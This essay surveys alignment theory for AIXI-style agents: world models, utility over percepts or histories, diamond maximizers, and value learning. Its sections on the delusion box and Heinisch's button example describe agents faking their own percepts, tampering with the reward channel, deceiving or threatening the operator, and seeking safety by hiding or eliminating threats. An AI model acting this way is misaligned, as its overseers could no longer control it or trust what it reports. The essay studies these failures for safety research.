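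Rosas and colleagues prove that, under this definition, the complete record of past actions and percepts always qualifies as a world model. They compare it to Funes, the Borges character who could not forget anything. This record generates every prediction correctly but contains only the agent's own experience.

They also show that causal states have a counterpart for agents that act, the ε-transducer, in which two histories share a state if they lead to the same forecasts whatever the agent does next. It is the unique smallest model among those whose state contains no information about the future beyond what the history already provides. Whatever world model an agent starts with, it ends up with the ε-transducer if it tracks its beliefs about the hidden states and merges all those that lead to the same forecasts. So, in a sense, all ideal predictors with the same interface converge on a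 common model.

A card-playing robot illustrates this common model. The robot has a deck of 13 cards and can either move the top card to the bottom or shuffle. It sees only whether the top card is red or black. A model of the deck itself needs a state for each of the 13! possible orders, or about 6.2 billion states. Rosas and colleagues argue that the robot can predict equally well by counting the red and black cards since the last shuffle, which takes roughly 13² states. That number seems too low, because the colours repeat in the same order once the robot has gone through the whole deck, and a perfect predictor would have to remember that order. But even remembering the colours in order takes at most about 16,000 states, none of which records a card's rank.

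If the robot's maker wants a king on top of the deck, the model with 6.2 billion states can express her goal and the canonical model cannot, because her goal concerns the cards rather than what the robot knows about them. The paper describes the larger model as an objective physical process "out there" and the canonical model as "epistemic", a record of what the robot knows. That record is all the robot needs to predict, and all that a robot with these senses could learn.

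The name "causal states" can suggest a stronger kind of causation than the mathematics establishes. Shalizi and Crutchfield say they use causation in the weakest sense possible, David Hume's, in which one kind of event regularly follows another. *Causal blankets* (2020) adds that causal states are guaranteed to show what would have happened under different conditions only if the system is fully observed. When part of the system is hidden, as it always is for an agent with a webcam, the states are causal only in Clive Granger's sense, which is about how well one thing helps to predict another.

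Letting a model's state contain more than the history reveals doesn't produce a better candidate. Rosas and colleagues show that merging equivalent states in such a model can lead to different minimal models depending on the starting point, and they know of no general algorithm for finding the smallest. Allowing negative "probabilities" makes even smaller models possible, but nobody can run these as simulations, and their states are hard to interpret. They conclude that no single world model is best for every purpose, since a more compact model can be harder to interpret. Researchers studying natural latents look for a weaker kind of agreement, in which accurate models need to share only certain concepts.

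The canonical model keeps a lot of information when the agent's senses are rich. It has to distinguish any two histories that would lead to different percepts under some course of action, so a diamond that the agent could later pick up and examine affects its states. The states are unlabelled, so someone would still have to work out which of them involve diamonds. But the agent might seal a box that, according to its deck-like models, may or may not contain a diamond, and launch it into space so that no later percept depends on what is inside. The canonical model then has no state that distinguishes a full box from an empty one, although a maker who wanted as many diamonds as possible would still care which it was.

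## Is it enough to define the goal over percepts?

A goal defined over percepts keeps its meaning through any ontology shift. AIXI already has such a goal, to maximize the sum of its rewards, and theorists have extended the model to many other goals over percepts and actions. For some of these goals, the agent has no best course of action, but a few mathematical conditions can prevent this. A more serious problem is that an agent able to control its own percepts may achieve its goal without doing what its maker wanted.

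### What an ontology shift leaves unchanged

The set of possible percept sequences never changes, as de Blanc noted, so a maker who defines her goal over percepts has fewer decisions to make. If her agent scores a point whenever the sensor in the earlier example reads 1, she doesn't have to decide what counts as a lamp.

She also doesn't have to choose between different lists of hypotheses, because expected utility now depends only on the predictions of the whole mixture. The choice of reference machine still matters, but only because it affects those predictions, which later percepts can correct.

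In AIXI, each percept contains a reward between 0 and 1. In the version that *Quantum AIXI* (2025) sets out, the agent values a possible future by the total

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … up to the end of the agent's life

where r₁ is the next reward and γ is a discount factor below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 1, 0 and 1 are worth 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. The internal states of the programs do not appear in this sum.

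AIXI's designers don't need to write down what earns a reward. According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI starts out very uncertain about the reward function and treats every computable one as a hypothesis. If someone presses a reward button whenever the room is warm, the agent can learn that warmth brings rewards. The person pressing the button recognizes when the room is warm, regardless of which theory of heat the agent currently favours.

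### Utility functions over whole histories

That person is also a weak point. In *Universal agents and utility functions* (2012), Anja Heinisch imagined that AIXI gets a reward whenever a man called Bob presses a button. A clever enough agent would realise it could threaten Bob, deceive him, or get someone else to take his place. Heinisch therefore replaced the sum of rewards with a single utility for each complete sequence of actions and percepts. Such a utility function can still add up rewards, but it can also assign high utility to any other pattern in the history. She conceded that this makes the maker's job harder, because the maker has to describe the pattern in advance instead of rewarding it when it appears.

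In *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012), Alex Mennen objected that Heinisch's function still depends only on what the agent can see and do. He made utility depend on the program and the agent's actions instead, so someone has to work out what is happening inside the program. Laurent Orseau designed "knowledge-seeking" agents, which get their utility from percepts that surprise them.

Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI can have any continuous utility function over histories, with or without rewards. They believe they are the first to treat this general case rigorously. In *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, Wyeth calls reward-seeking a product of the time when Hutter devised AIXI, not a fundamental feature of it.

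The word "continuous" excludes goals that an agent would always do better to postpone. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first takes a certain action. Acting at step 2 earns 0.5, and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so no policy is best. Mennen had used almost the same example thirteen years earlier, and his agent would have waited forever. As a fallback, he suggested that the agent could pick, at the start, a policy that comes within some tiny amount of the upper limit, and then stick to it.

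A utility function is continuous if, along every infinite history, the best and worst final utilities still possible after n steps converge as n grows. A discounted sum of rewards is continuous. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, everything after the tenth step can change the total by at most about 0.001. The utility function in the postponed-action example is not continuous, because however long the agent has waited, its final utility could still be 0 or very nearly 1. If the utility function is continuous and the sets of actions and percepts are finite, an optimal policy always exists.

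Some natural goals fail the same test. The goal "the camera shows a diamond at some point" has a utility of 1 if it is met and 0 if it is not, and both values remain possible until a diamond appears. The maker would have to add a preference about timing, for example by halving the utility for every step before the diamond appears.

### When the percepts stop

Defining a utility function over histories also requires deciding how to treat the probability missing from the universal prior. In the earlier example, the predictor gave probability 0.5 to a 0 and 0.4 to a 1, leaving 0.1 for programs that print nothing more. Suppose a 1 is worth 1 to the agent and a 0 is worth 0.5. The agent's expected utility depends on how the agent treats the missing 0.1.

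One can read the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. The maker then has to assign utilities to histories that stop. If stopping here has utility 0, the expected utility is 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

The alternative that Wyeth and Hutter propose is to treat the missing probability as ignorance. Some hypotheses have failed to predict what comes next, so the agent considers every probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the predictor does. It then uses the Choquet integral, which here equals the lowest expected utility under any of those distributions. In the example, the lowest figure comes from assigning the missing 0.1 to the less valuable bit, which gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. (Solomonoff's rescaling gives about 0.72.)

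The choice between the readings can change what the agent does. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous", action 1 always pays a reward of 1. Action 2 pays a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The weights on the rewards are again 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth

1 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1

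Always taking action 2 brings in the first reward with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. Each weight therefore has to be multiplied by the probability that the agent is still there to collect the reward:

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

On the death reading, the agent should play safe. Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet integral gives the risky policy a higher value than the death reading does, because the possible rewards in this environment do not include 0. The worst continuation the agent can consider after the percepts stop is a reward of 1 at every later step. These imagined rewards add 2/3 on average, so the risky policy is worth 4/3 and beats the safe one, even though the rule always assumes the worst. Adding 0 to the possible rewards would lower the risky policy's value to 2/3 and reverse the recommendation, even if the environment still never gave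 a reward of 0.

The death reading is also awkward because it counts death as a reward of 0 from then on, so adding the same amount to every reward can change which policy is best, which it normally doesn't. Subtracting 3 from both rewards in the perilous environment makes them −2 for the safe action and −1 for the risky one. The risky policy is then better, with a value of −1/3 against −2 for the safe one, partly because an early death spares the agent further losses. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work by Martin and colleagues on the suicidal behaviour of agents whose rewards are all negative.

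Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match an agent's real chance of dying, and they concede that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. They argue for the Choquet integral partly on grounds of computability. If the agent's beliefs and its utility function are lower semicomputable, and utility is continuous and never negative, then the Choquet value of a policy is also lower semicomputable, so an algorithm can approximate it from below. If the missing probability is instead read as the chance of death, the value may not be lower semicomputable, for example when rewards can be negative.

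The gain is modest because the agent has to compare two values to choose an action, and while both estimates are still rising, either may overtake the other. Wyeth and Hutter add that existing methods for approximating AIXI arbitrarily well need only a weaker kind of computability. In a note on the paper, *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth says that it omits complete proofs and does not address how to write a utility function that is both safe and useful, which he doubts is easy.

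### Goals with no upper limit

A maker who wants as many diamonds as possible might set no upper limit on utility. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) assumes that the agent gives every computable environment a nonzero probability, with a computable lower limit on each probability, and that utility depends only on percepts. It shows that if utility is also computable and has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit either, expected utility is always undefined.

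Suppose utility is the number of 1s a sensor sends before its first 0. A program that sends 10¹⁰⁰ ones and then a zero can be very short, because the number has a short description. If the program is 60 bits long, its weight is about 10⁻¹⁸, so it alone contributes about 10⁸² to the expected utility. A slightly longer program can send far more ones and contribute even more.

The proof generalizes this idea by going through a list of all programs and tracking the largest number printed so far. No computable function stays ahead of this record forever, so the record repeatedly exceeds the inverse of the programs' probabilities. For each record-breaking number, de Blanc constructs an environment that agrees with everything the agent has seen and then sends percepts worth at least that number. Infinitely many of these environments contribute at least 1 each to the expected utility, so the sum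 doesn't converge. More evidence doesn't help, because these environments are built to fit whatever the agent has seen.

He lists four possible remedies. One is to let utility depend on something other than percepts, in which case the theorem doesn't apply, although a similar one might. Another is to use an uncomputable utility function. For example, if the utility of a percept sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity, utility has no upper limit but every policy has a finite expected utility. The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses, which would exclude some computable worlds. The simplest remedy is to bound utility, which guarantees that the sum converges.

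The last remedy is automatic for Wyeth and Hutter's agents, because a continuous function over histories is always bounded when there are finitely many possible actions and percepts. But bounds change the goal. If no history can be worth more than 1, another million diamonds must eventually add almost no value, however many the maker wanted.

De Blanc thought his most questionable assumption was that utility depends on percepts at all. He compared it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends rather than the family and friends themselves.

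### The delusion box

An agent that cares only about its percepts can benefit from falsifying them. According to LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) studies the problem with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's input. As part of each action, the agent can send the box a program, which the box applies to whatever the world sends. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but an agent that seeks rewards can program it to replace every reward with 1.

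Bill Hibbard restates their argument in *Model-based Utility Functions*. Let P be the probability, according to the agent, that there is a delusion box, and let r be the average reward the agent expects if there is one and it doesn't use it. Then:

value of using the box ≥ P × 1

value of not using it ≤ P × r + (1 − P) × 1

The first line assumes that an agent that tries to use a box that isn't there may get nothing. The second assumes that an agent in a world without a box gets the maximum reward for behaving normally. Even on these assumptions, which both favour honest behaviour, using the box is better whenever

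P > P × r + 1 − P

Collecting the terms in P gives P × (2 − r) > 1, so the agent will use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). This threshold is about 0.83 if honest work earns an average reward of 0.8, and about 0.67 if it earns 0.5. The maker can raise the threshold by rewarding honest work more generously, but it stays below 1 unless honest work always earns the maximum reward.

The agent may well turn to the box sooner. If it lost nothing by trying to use a box that isn't there, it would gain by trying at any P above zero. Hibbard adds that exploration can bring P arbitrarily close to 1 and that the argument does not depend on which prior the agent uses. Better induction therefore doesn't help, and may only let the agent find the box faster.

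These arguments are not full proofs. Ring and Orseau call them "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, and Hibbard agrees they are incomplete, although they look formal. For instance, they assume the agent has already explored enough to be as confident as necessary that the box exists. They still show where the incentive comes from, and the algebra for the reward-seeking agent is hard to dispute once P is high.

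Goals without rewards can be even more vulnerable. Ring and Orseau describe a goal-seeking agent that succeeds when its observations first match a certain pattern, and the value of success halves with each step. Suppose the honest route takes ten steps, but the shortest matching sequence has only three observations. Success is worth 2⁻¹⁰ by the honest route and 2⁻³ through the box, so the agent does better using the box if the chance that it works exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. If the pattern is a diamond on camera, the agent will prefer to fake the picture unless making a diamond is nearly as quick.

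A deluded agent may still be harmful. The reward-seeking agent only needs to falsify its rewards, so it can still receive accurate information about everything else. Ring and Orseau consider what happens if the world can also rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box has exactly the same best policy as an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. They suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box, which it could reach by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

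The exception is the knowledge-seeking agent. Its utility is higher when its history was less probable in advance, so it gains by ruling out as many programs as possible. It can learn nothing more about the world from output that it has programmed the delusion box to produce. Ring and Orseau conclude that an optimal knowledge-seeking agent, one that already knows which environment it is in, "will not consistently use the delusion box", and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. This agent's utility is also a function of its history, so a percept-based goal doesn't always lead to delusion. It leads to delusion when the agent can produce a high-scoring history for itself more easily than it can get one from the world. But Hibbard observes that knowledge-seeking agents have very specialized utility functions, whereas people want agents to do many other things.

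Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, accept that reward-maximizing agents have an incentive to tamper with the reward sensor. In their alternative, the agent treats rewards as evidence about a utility function it is trying to learn, and a constraint on its actions removes the incentive to tamper.

Since histories contain actions as well as percepts, a maker could also assign a low utility to any history in which the agent programs the box. Mennen thinks this is a slight improvement but warns that the agent would exploit any flaw in the prohibition. An agent forbidden to reprogram its camera could still hang a photograph of a diamond in front of the lens. The maker would have to anticipate every such trick and describe it in terms of actions and percepts.

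A maker could avoid listing the tricks by setting each history's utility to the probable number of diamonds, given everything the agent has done and seen. A photograph would then add no utility, because the history would include the agent hanging it up. This is formally a goal over histories, and it would still apply after any ontology shift. But to calculate the probable number of diamonds, the agent needs an interpretation map for each program, which defining the goal over percepts was meant to avoid.

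## How could a utility function read the inside of a learned program?

A utility function can apply to the inside of a program if someone assigns a value to each internal state of every program. The agent can then average those values over all the programs and all the internal histories they might have gone through. Mathematically, the result is another utility function over histories, so it poses no new problem for the agent, but assigning the values is difficult. A strict rule for recognizing diamonds or lamps matches nothing in most programs, while a permissive one can produce matches in any program.

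### The diamond maximizer

Eliezer Yudkowsky posed the diamond maximizer problem in 2015. According to Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, the task is to describe a program that, given a large enough computer, would make about as much diamond as any agent physically could. Any nucleus with six protons counts as a carbon atom, and the utility of a history of the universe is the total time that all its carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms.

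Maximizing diamonds is a deliberately simple goal. Almost everyone agrees on what a diamond is, though not on what makes a life go well, so any remaining difficulty can't be due to the complexity of human values. An easier version, the "unreflective" diamond maximizer, runs on a computer outside the world it acts on and never meets agents that can predict its choices. Ontology identification may be the main difficulty left in this version, according to the entry.

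Soares (2015) writes in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* that any detailed model of a world with diamonds plausibly has some structure that roughly corresponds to atoms, though the correspondence may be convoluted and full of edge cases.

Arbital doesn't prove its claim that no general rule can find the diamonds in an arbitrary program, but an example shows why a simple rule would fail. Suppose the rule identifies carbon atoms by a certain pattern of bits on the working tape. A programmer could rewrite any program to store every bit flipped and flip it back before using it. The new program would make the same predictions and be only slightly longer, but the rule would no longer find the carbon in it. The programmer could extend the rule to check for flipped bits, but there are infinitely many other ways to encode the data.

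A commenter on Arbital's page considers the problem an artifact of the example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition by hand, but an agent could learn from its percepts what the word refers to. It could then use the same method again after a change in physics. The commenter still thinks that getting agents to care about the world is a real problem. A learned definition of diamond would have to assign a number to each program, so the form of that function matters whether the definition is learned or written by hand.

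### Turning internal states into a utility for histories

Let h be the agent's history and q a program that fits it. The internal history z is the sequence of states that q passes through while it produces the percepts in h. If u(q, z) is the utility of that internal history, the utility of h is

U(h) = the sum over all q and z of w(q | h) × P(z | h, q) × u(q, z)

w(q | h) is the program's posterior weight, and P(z | h, q) is the probability that q went through z, given h. A deterministic program has one possible z for each history, but a program that involves chance may have many.

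For example, suppose a history ends with the agent launching a sealed box into space, and a diamond in the box has utility 1. Under a program with a posterior weight of 0.7, the box certainly contains a diamond. Under the only other program, with a weight of 0.3, a coin toss determined whether the diamond went in. The utility of the history is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

Choosing actions with U gives the same results as choosing them with u. To see why, suppose that the prior weights w(q) are fixed, that u lies between 0 and 1, and that the agent lives for a fixed number of steps, with a percept at each. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Its expected utility is

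V(π) = the sum over all h, q and z of π(h) × w(q) × q(h) × P(z | h, q) × u(q, z)

where π(h) is the probability that the policy picks the actions in h, given the percepts, and q(h) is the probability that the program sends the percepts in h, given the actions. Let ξ(h) be the probability that the whole mixture gives to those percepts. By Bayes' rule, w(q) × q(h) equals ξ(h) × w(q | h). Substituting this and adding up over q and z first gives

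V(π) = the sum over all h of π(h) × ξ(h) × U(h)

This is the expected value of U for an agent that follows π. The step uses the law of iterated expectation, by which averaging a quantity within groups and then averaging the group averages gives the overall average. It works here because U does not depend on the policy. The factor π(h) is the same for every program, so it cancels out of the posterior weights. Because u is bounded, the sums converge and can be taken in any order.

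So for any fixed prior, every bounded goal about the insides of programs is equivalent to some goal over histories. This could suggest that AIXI with a general utility function already solves the problem, and benjyhirsch made a similar point on LessWrong in response to Soares's paper. He argued that an agent has to decide on the basis of its observations, so its values may as well be a function of its history, although he conceded that this moves the ontological difficulty into the definition of the function. In his announcement of the paper, *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (So8res, 2015), Soares accepts that the utility function must ultimately take percepts as input. But he objects that to maximize diamonds, the function would have to compute the expected state of the world from the observations and then count the diamonds in it, which he calls "most of an AGI".

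In AIXI, universal induction already supplies the posterior weights, and each program determines the probabilities of its own internal histories. But someone still has to define the utility function u(q, z) for every program that will ever carry weight.

If the agent's lifetime is infinite, U may violate Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition even when u is very simple. Suppose the sealed box contains a diamond under one program but not under another, so that u is always 1 for the first program and always 0 for the second. The first program sends a 1 with probability 3/4 at each step, and the second with probability 1/2. If the proportion of 1s settles at 3/4, the posterior weight of the first program approaches 1, and so does the agent's estimate of the utility. If it settles at 1/2, both approach 0. Either outcome is still possible after any finite number of readings, so the best and worst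 possible final utilities never converge.

An optimal policy may still exist, but Wyeth and Hutter's theorem no longer guarantees it. One remedy is to score the agent at every step on its current estimate of the diamonds, up to some maximum, and give later steps less weight. The total is then continuous, because late steps barely affect it. By iterated expectation, each estimate is correct on average, so each policy's expected score is the same as if someone counted the diamonds directly at each step.

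### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

*Model-based Utility Functions* proposes a way to obtain u(q, z). Bill Hibbard motivates it with the example of his dogs, whose happiness matters to him. They are out of sight, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen. He judges their happiness from his mental model of the world, not from what he can currently see or hear, so he has a reason to keep the model accurate.

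His agent spends a training period learning about its environment. It then picks the most probable program, the q that maximizes

P(h | q) × 2^(−length of q)

and calculates utility from that program's internal history. This amounts to using the general formula with all the posterior weight on one program. The agent's maker doesn't know in advance what the program will look like, so she writes a specification, such as a description or a picture, and an algorithm matches it to some structure in the learned model. Hibbard assumes that such an algorithm exists and doesn't go into how it works.

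He illustrates the idea with a world that has three binary variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new value of s is normally 1 if the previous values of r and v differed and 0 if they were equal, but with probability 0.01 it comes out the other way round. Without these errors, and unless all three variables start at 0, the world repeats a cycle of seven states:

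| Step | s (observed) | r (hidden) | v (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent observes only s and v, but it can tell that something is hidden. The readings are 1 and 0 at both step 1 and step 4, yet different readings follow, and two binary variables have too few states for a seven-step cycle. A third variable would explain this. Hibbard wrote a short program to test all 1,458 combinations of rules and starting values that are as simple as the true ones, and only the true rules fit the observations.

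At each step the agent guesses a bit and scores 1 if the guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed". In the learned model, only the variable r matches this description. The agent can also replace both of its readings with any values it chooses, so it has a simple delusion box.

The agent leaves its sensors alone. It has no reason to use the box, because false readings don't change r, and r determines the score. True readings are valuable because the hidden variable always equals the previous value of s, so an agent that watches s can guess correctly every time. If it replaces its readings, it has to predict s from the last values it saw, and it misses any errors that have occurred since then. After s has changed unseen 7 times, its guess is right with a probability of about 96%. This falls to 72% after 70 changes and to 51%, hardly better than a coin toss, after 350.

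The variable doesn't have to be hidden. In a second example, the agent tries to predict a variable that it can observe. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then changes at random. The agent averages 0.875 per step with true readings and 0.5 with false ones. Hibbard also proves that an agent able to rewrite itself would not change its utility function if it makes only changes that are improvements by its current utility function and the environment can't read or alter its program.

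These results depend on noise, which continually makes the agent's information outdated. Hibbard notes that once an agent has an accurate model of a deterministic world, it gains nothing from further observation. It still wouldn't gain from false readings, but it would no longer lose anything from them.

He also acknowledges that two examples don't prove anything about a broad class of agents. Even in the first example, he can argue only that the agent will very probably learn the right model. The errors in s might happen to coincide with the agent's guesses, and the agent could then learn a model in which its guesses cause the errors.

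Matching a specification to the learned model is harder with universal induction. Hibbard's learned model is a list of variables with rules for updating them, and exactly one is hidden, so the specification can refer to it as "the variable that is not observed." That description would be ambiguous if there were two hidden variables and would match nothing if there were none. Without a match, the agent would either fail or keep learning to look for one. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work, which is plausible if they also know the model's format. But the programs in universal induction don't come with a list of variables, so even "the variable that is not observed" has no clear meaning in them.

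Using a single program also discards information. Suppose one action is better under the most probable program, which has 40% of the posterior weight, and a second action is better under three other programs with 20% each. If the stakes are equal under all four, the general formula selects the second action, but Hibbard's agent takes the first. Hibbard prefers a single model partly because it makes utility computable, but there is no known algorithm for finding the most probable program, so in practice the agent would need an approximation.

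### What to do when a program contains no lamp

The three programs for the blinking light show what can go wrong with either approach. Program A, which contains a blinking lamp, has 0.4% of the weight. Program B, which only flips a stored bit, has 99.6%, and program C, in which the lamp is off, has 0.02%. Hibbard's agent would pick B, where the specification "lamp" matches nothing. An agent using the general formula would find lamps in A and C but would still need a value for B.

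The obvious solution is a default. Let a lit lamp be worth 1, an unlit lamp 0, and a program without a lamp some constant c. Suppose that the agent's last action is to press one of two buttons, after which it receives no more percepts. Under A, the left button leaves the lamp on for good and the right button leaves it off. Under C it is the other way round. The expected utilities are

left button: 0.0039 × 1 + 0.9959 × c + 0.0002 × 0

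right button: 0.0039 × 0 + 0.9959 × c + 0.0002 × 1

B has almost all the weight, but its term is the same in both lines, so it can't affect the decision, whatever c is. The agent presses the left button because A outweighs C, so its choice depends on about 0.4% of the weight.

Arbital states the general principle that a utility function constant across a class of universes leads to the same behaviour as a prior that gives those universes zero probability. An agent that uses a default therefore acts as if certain that its maker's ontology is correct.

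This is harmless if there is no lamp under B, because the agent then has nothing to gain or lose there, but it is harmful if there is a lamp and the map has failed to detect it. Suppose an agent has the goal of keeping caloric in a room, and its map finds caloric only in programs that simulate Lavoisier's fluid. As evidence for the molecular theory accumulates, the fluid programs lose nearly all their weight but still determine everything the agent does. The surviving fluid programs are also the strangest, because they must account for all the evidence for molecules in some other way. The agent would plan its actions around those explanations and fail to keep the people in the room warm.

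The value of c does matter if the agent can create or destroy lamps. Suppose c, the utility of every state without a lamp, is 0.5. Under C, where the lamp is off, smashing it would raise the utility from 0 to 0.5. If c were 1, an agent in an empty room would have no reason to build a lamp. Setting c to 0 avoids both results, but it makes the agent indifferent between a broken lamp and one that is switched off, and the maker may prefer one to the other.

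### Maps that find whatever they look for

A maker could avoid defaults by using a more permissive interpretation map, one that searches each program for anything that behaves like a lamp under some decoding rather than for one particular pattern. This would find the lamp in a program that stores its bits flipped. But philosophers who study computation have found that a sufficiently permissive search would turn up a lamp in every program.

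*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) asks what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a given computation. It attributes an early answer to Hilary Putnam, that the system's states must map to the computation's states so that whenever the computation moves from one state to the next, the system makes the corresponding move. Triviality arguments then convinced many philosophers that this condition is too weak. For instance, a clock is in a different state every second. Someone could pair these states in order with the states of a chess program in the middle of a game, and the clock would then count as playing chess.

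Suppose a program that only counts seconds has a working tape of ten bits, and so 1,024 possible states. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to label each state "lamp on" or "lamp off". If the program never repeats a state, some labelling will match any chosen sequence of lit and unlit seconds, so all the information about the lamp is in the labelling. The same program can be paired with the history of a room that gains a tonne of diamond every second, which would fool a diamond maximizer.

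The philosopher David Chalmers replied that a mapping must preserve causal structure. The system must divide into parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and influence one another in the same way. The correspondence must also cover what would happen in situations that never arise. The clock fails this test because nothing in it corresponds to moving a different piece and getting a different reply.

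Geiger and colleagues make this idea precise with the theory of causal abstraction. A map passes their test if changing the system and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the computation. They apply the test to a small neural network and a circuit that takes two pairs of inputs, checks whether each pair matches, and then checks whether the two answers agree. One unit in the network holds the amount by which the first input in a pair exceeds the second, or zero if it doesn't, and another does the same in reverse. The two units are equal exactly when the inputs match, so "these units are equal" translates into "this pair matches". Setting the units to the values they would have for a different pair of inputs changes the network's final output as the circuit predicts.

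A maker could test a supposed lamp in the same way, by switching it off in the program's memory and checking that the predicted sensor readings show darkness. A's lamp would pass, but B's stored bit might well pass too, since changing it also changes the next reading. A more detailed test could require the lamp to have a bulb, a wire and a switch that interact properly, which a single bit cannot match.

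Even causal tests can be too weak if the maps are flexible enough. Some work on neural networks uses "alignment maps", which *Parasite Features* (2026) defines as learned one-to-one functions that expose latent variables in a network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that an alignment map between a network and an algorithm always exists. It compares three kinds of map. The simplest assigns each variable in the algorithm to its own units in the network, the second allows linear combinations of units, and the third uses a reversible neural network that can be made as complex as the experimenter likes. As the maps become more complex, they match algorithms even to networks that cannot perform the task, because a powerful enough map can do the computation itself.

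This suggests penalizing maps for their length, as universal induction does for programs. Suppose a map of n bits gets weight 2⁻ⁿ. A map that only specifies where A stores the state of its lamp might need 15 bits. A map that finds the same lamp in a program that counts seconds has to contain the lamp's entire history. If the lamp's behaviour is irregular, that may take 1,000 bits, making the map's weight 2⁹⁸⁵ times smaller. A complicated map can still be preferred if its extra bits improve it enough to offset the lower weight. This matters because carbon atoms may be complicated arrangements of something physicists have yet to discover.

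A length penalty cannot define the goal on its own, because the shortest maps are worthless, such as "count the ones on the working tape". The maker still needs a test that maps must pass before she compares their lengths. She also needs a language for measuring length, and this choice matters more than the choice of reference machine for programs. A program that has a high weight only because of an odd reference machine will lose that weight if it predicts badly. A map makes no predictions, so observations cannot correct a bad choice of language.

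The maker must also decide how the penalty enters the utility function. If it scales down the utility, programs that need long maps have less influence. Suppose two programs have equal weight, but one needs a 15-bit map and the other a 25-bit map. Differences in utility under the second program then count only 1/1024 as much, so the agent behaves almost as if that program had been refuted, merely because its lamp is harder to find. This could easily happen to the best programs, since a program may be short because it compresses its description of the world, which then takes a long map to unpack. If the maker instead uses the penalty only to rank the maps within each program, every program keeps its full influence. But the agent will then use the best available map even for a program that contains no lamp, unless the maker sets a maximum length. The maker must then choose a default value for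 any program whose maps all exceed that length.

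## Can the goal be tied to whatever causes certain percepts?

A maker who can't describe a diamond inside a program she has never seen can still show the agent pictures of diamonds and make the goal "more of whatever caused these pictures". This definition starts from percepts, which every program predicts, so the agent can reapply it after any ontology shift. But it may not lead to diamonds. The cause that best fits the pictures may lie in the camera or in the person who labelled them, and a program need not separate the world from the agent's place in it. Another argument is that much of the posterior weight could go to programs in which a civilization simulating the agent produces the pictures.

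### Labelled pictures

Suppose the maker holds a thousand stones up to the agent's webcam and labels each picture "diamond" or "not diamond". Arbital suggests that the agent could identify diamonds as the causes of the pictures labeled "diamond", if its models are transparent enough to find causes in them.

A picture of a diamond has many causes, including the stone, the lamp above it, the lens and the sensor chip. Changing any of these in a program's memory would change the predicted picture. The labels rule out the lamp and the lens, which were the same for diamonds and for glass and so can't explain why the labels differ. That leaves whatever was present in the model for every picture labelled "diamond" and absent for all the others.

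The same method works well for heat. If the maker labels some rooms "warm" and others "cold", the distinguishing feature is the amount of caloric under Lavoisier's theory and the energy of the moving molecules under the molecular theory. The maker doesn't have to foresee the molecular theory. An agent with this goal would light the stove under either theory.

The commenter who called the diamond problem an artifact of its example makes a general case for this kind of indirect specification. The commenter argues that no serious proposal attaches nouns by hand to parts of a particular ontology. An agent that learns a language has to work out from its percepts how words correspond to a world it doesn't yet know. It can relearn the word "programmer" under new physics by whatever mechanism it first learned it. More likely, its beliefs about what the word refers to will shift along with its physical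 theories, and will even help guide the new ones. Six months later the commenter still considered this a serious objection, and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised it independently.

The argument is a good answer to the worry about ontology shifts, because a method that finds the right thing in one model may well find it in the next. But a method that picks out the wrong thing will also keep picking it out in later models.

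Several causes may fit the labels equally well. Arbital recommends that the agent then ask its programmers which one they meant, instead of maximizing a probability-weighted mixture of them all. To ask them, the agent has to know who they are. If the maker defines them as whoever appears on a certain webcam, the agent could put someone else in front of it. If she defines them as particular people, the agent has to find those people in its model, which is the same problem as finding diamonds there.

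### Dewey's value learners

In 2011 Daniel Dewey designed an agent that can act while it is still uncertain about its goal. *Value learning*, an entry on LessWrong, quotes his proposal to give the agent "a pool of possible utility functions" instead of a single one, together with a probability for each function given the agent's history. The value of an action is then

the sum over all h of P(h | action) × the sum over all U of P(U | h) × U(h)

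where h is a possible complete history and U is a utility function from the pool. *Value learners & wireheading* points out that the agent scores each possible future with the probabilities that would hold if that future came to pass, and not with its present ones.

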